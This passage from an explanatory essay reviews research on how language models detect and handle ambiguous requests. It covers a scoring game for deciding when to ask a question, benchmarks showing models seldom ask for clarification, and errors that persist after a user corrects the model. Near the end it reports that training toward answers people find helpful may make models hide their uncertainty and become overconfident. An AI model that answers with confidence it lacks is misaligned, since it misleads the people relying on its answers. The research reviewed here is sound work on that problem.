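Mercutio means both "serious" and "buried", so giving each a probability of one half would wrongly describe a listener who can't tell which he means. The program can add "both" to its list. A line with eight associations would have 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible combinations, which is still a short list for a computer. Open texture causes more trouble, because the right answer may not be on any list. A program that sorts pictures of plants can notice that a new one doesn't fit its categories, but then, like Hart's judges, it has no ready-made category to use, and it needs some way of inventing one.

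Some choices to leave a meaning open are calculations. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) describes a building game in which a model gained 10 points for building the right structure, lost 10 for a wrong one, and could give up 5 points to ask a question first. If the model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 points on average. Asking earns 10 − 5 = 5 points, assuming the answer makes the right structure clear. The model should therefore ask whenever *p* is below 0.75. In a trial version without the 5-point deduction, models asked a question almost every time an instruction was incomplete.

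In the game, an open meaning is only a temporary nuisance. Hart's legislator leaves one open for a different reason: she doesn't yet know how to weigh quiet against toy cars, so she has no scores to put into the formula. The mother in Murdoch's example was in the same position when she looked again at her daughter-in-law. But a program could also revise its targets when new cases came up, so it too could leave a meaning open for this reason.

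### What language models do with an unclear request

Researchers have mostly tested whether language models detect and resolve ambiguity, not whether they can use it well. An early test was the AmbiEnt benchmark of 2023. As *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (2026) explains, it contains pairs of sentences whose logical relation can change with the interpretation, so a pair may have several right answers. Human judges accepted only 32 per cent of attempts by GPT-4, then a leading model, to spell out the different meanings.

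Newer models do better, at least when told to look for ambiguity. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) planted three ambiguities in each business task and required models to name exactly three. About 92 per cent of the ambiguities Claude 4.5 Sonnet named were correct, as were about 88 per cent of GPT-5.1's. More reasoning also helps. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), which tests words like "this" and "here" whose meaning depends on the situation, GPT-5.2 scored 0.16 with no reasoning and 0.69 with a medium amount.

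A model's internal activity may also reflect an ambiguity that its answers miss. *Trick or Neat* (2025) found that most models were poor at identifying ambiguous sentences when asked, but a simple statistical test of their internal activity reliably identified those sentences.

A model can recognise an ambiguity and still not ask about it. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten older models a thousand questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous ones, but also flagged many clear ones. When given only the questions, the models nearly always answered, and none asked for clarification more than about 5 per cent of the time. Strictly speaking, "Who played Annie?" has one meaning and leaves out a detail, but the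 model still has to guess which film the user means.

*Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (Dutta, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found the same habit in Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A simulated user asked a question with one interpretation in mind and corrected the model if it chose another. On general-knowledge questions, only about three conversations in ten contained neither a wrong assumption nor an unnecessary clarifying question. This sounds worse than it is, because the questions had 3.2 interpretations on average and each interpretation got its own conversation. A model that always answered immediately would therefore assume wrongly in about two-thirds of them. Real users probably mean the most obvious interpretation more often than the simulated users did.

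Telling GPT-5.4 to ask a question whenever it detected ambiguity cut its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation. But conversations more than doubled in length, and the model often repeated questions or asked about things that didn't matter to the user. Knowing which ambiguities matter is an instance of the relevance problem. Instructions based on the model's earlier mistakes raised the share of clean conversations from 32 to 39 per cent.

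A wrong guess can go on affecting a model after the user corrects it. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting, learns that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure, and still produces something that reads like a presentation to the board. In the paper's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded on 50 per cent of tasks when the clarification came before the unclear request and 43 per cent when it came after, although it had the same information by the end. Part of the gap could come from the order alone, since models may give more weight to what they read last.

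These habits may come from how companies train models. Su and Cardie suggest that training rewards answers people find helpful, so models learn not to express uncertainty. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Chinese Ambiguity Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text preserved some of the different meanings of ambiguous Chinese sentences, while further training to follow instructions made models overconfident and less uncertain.
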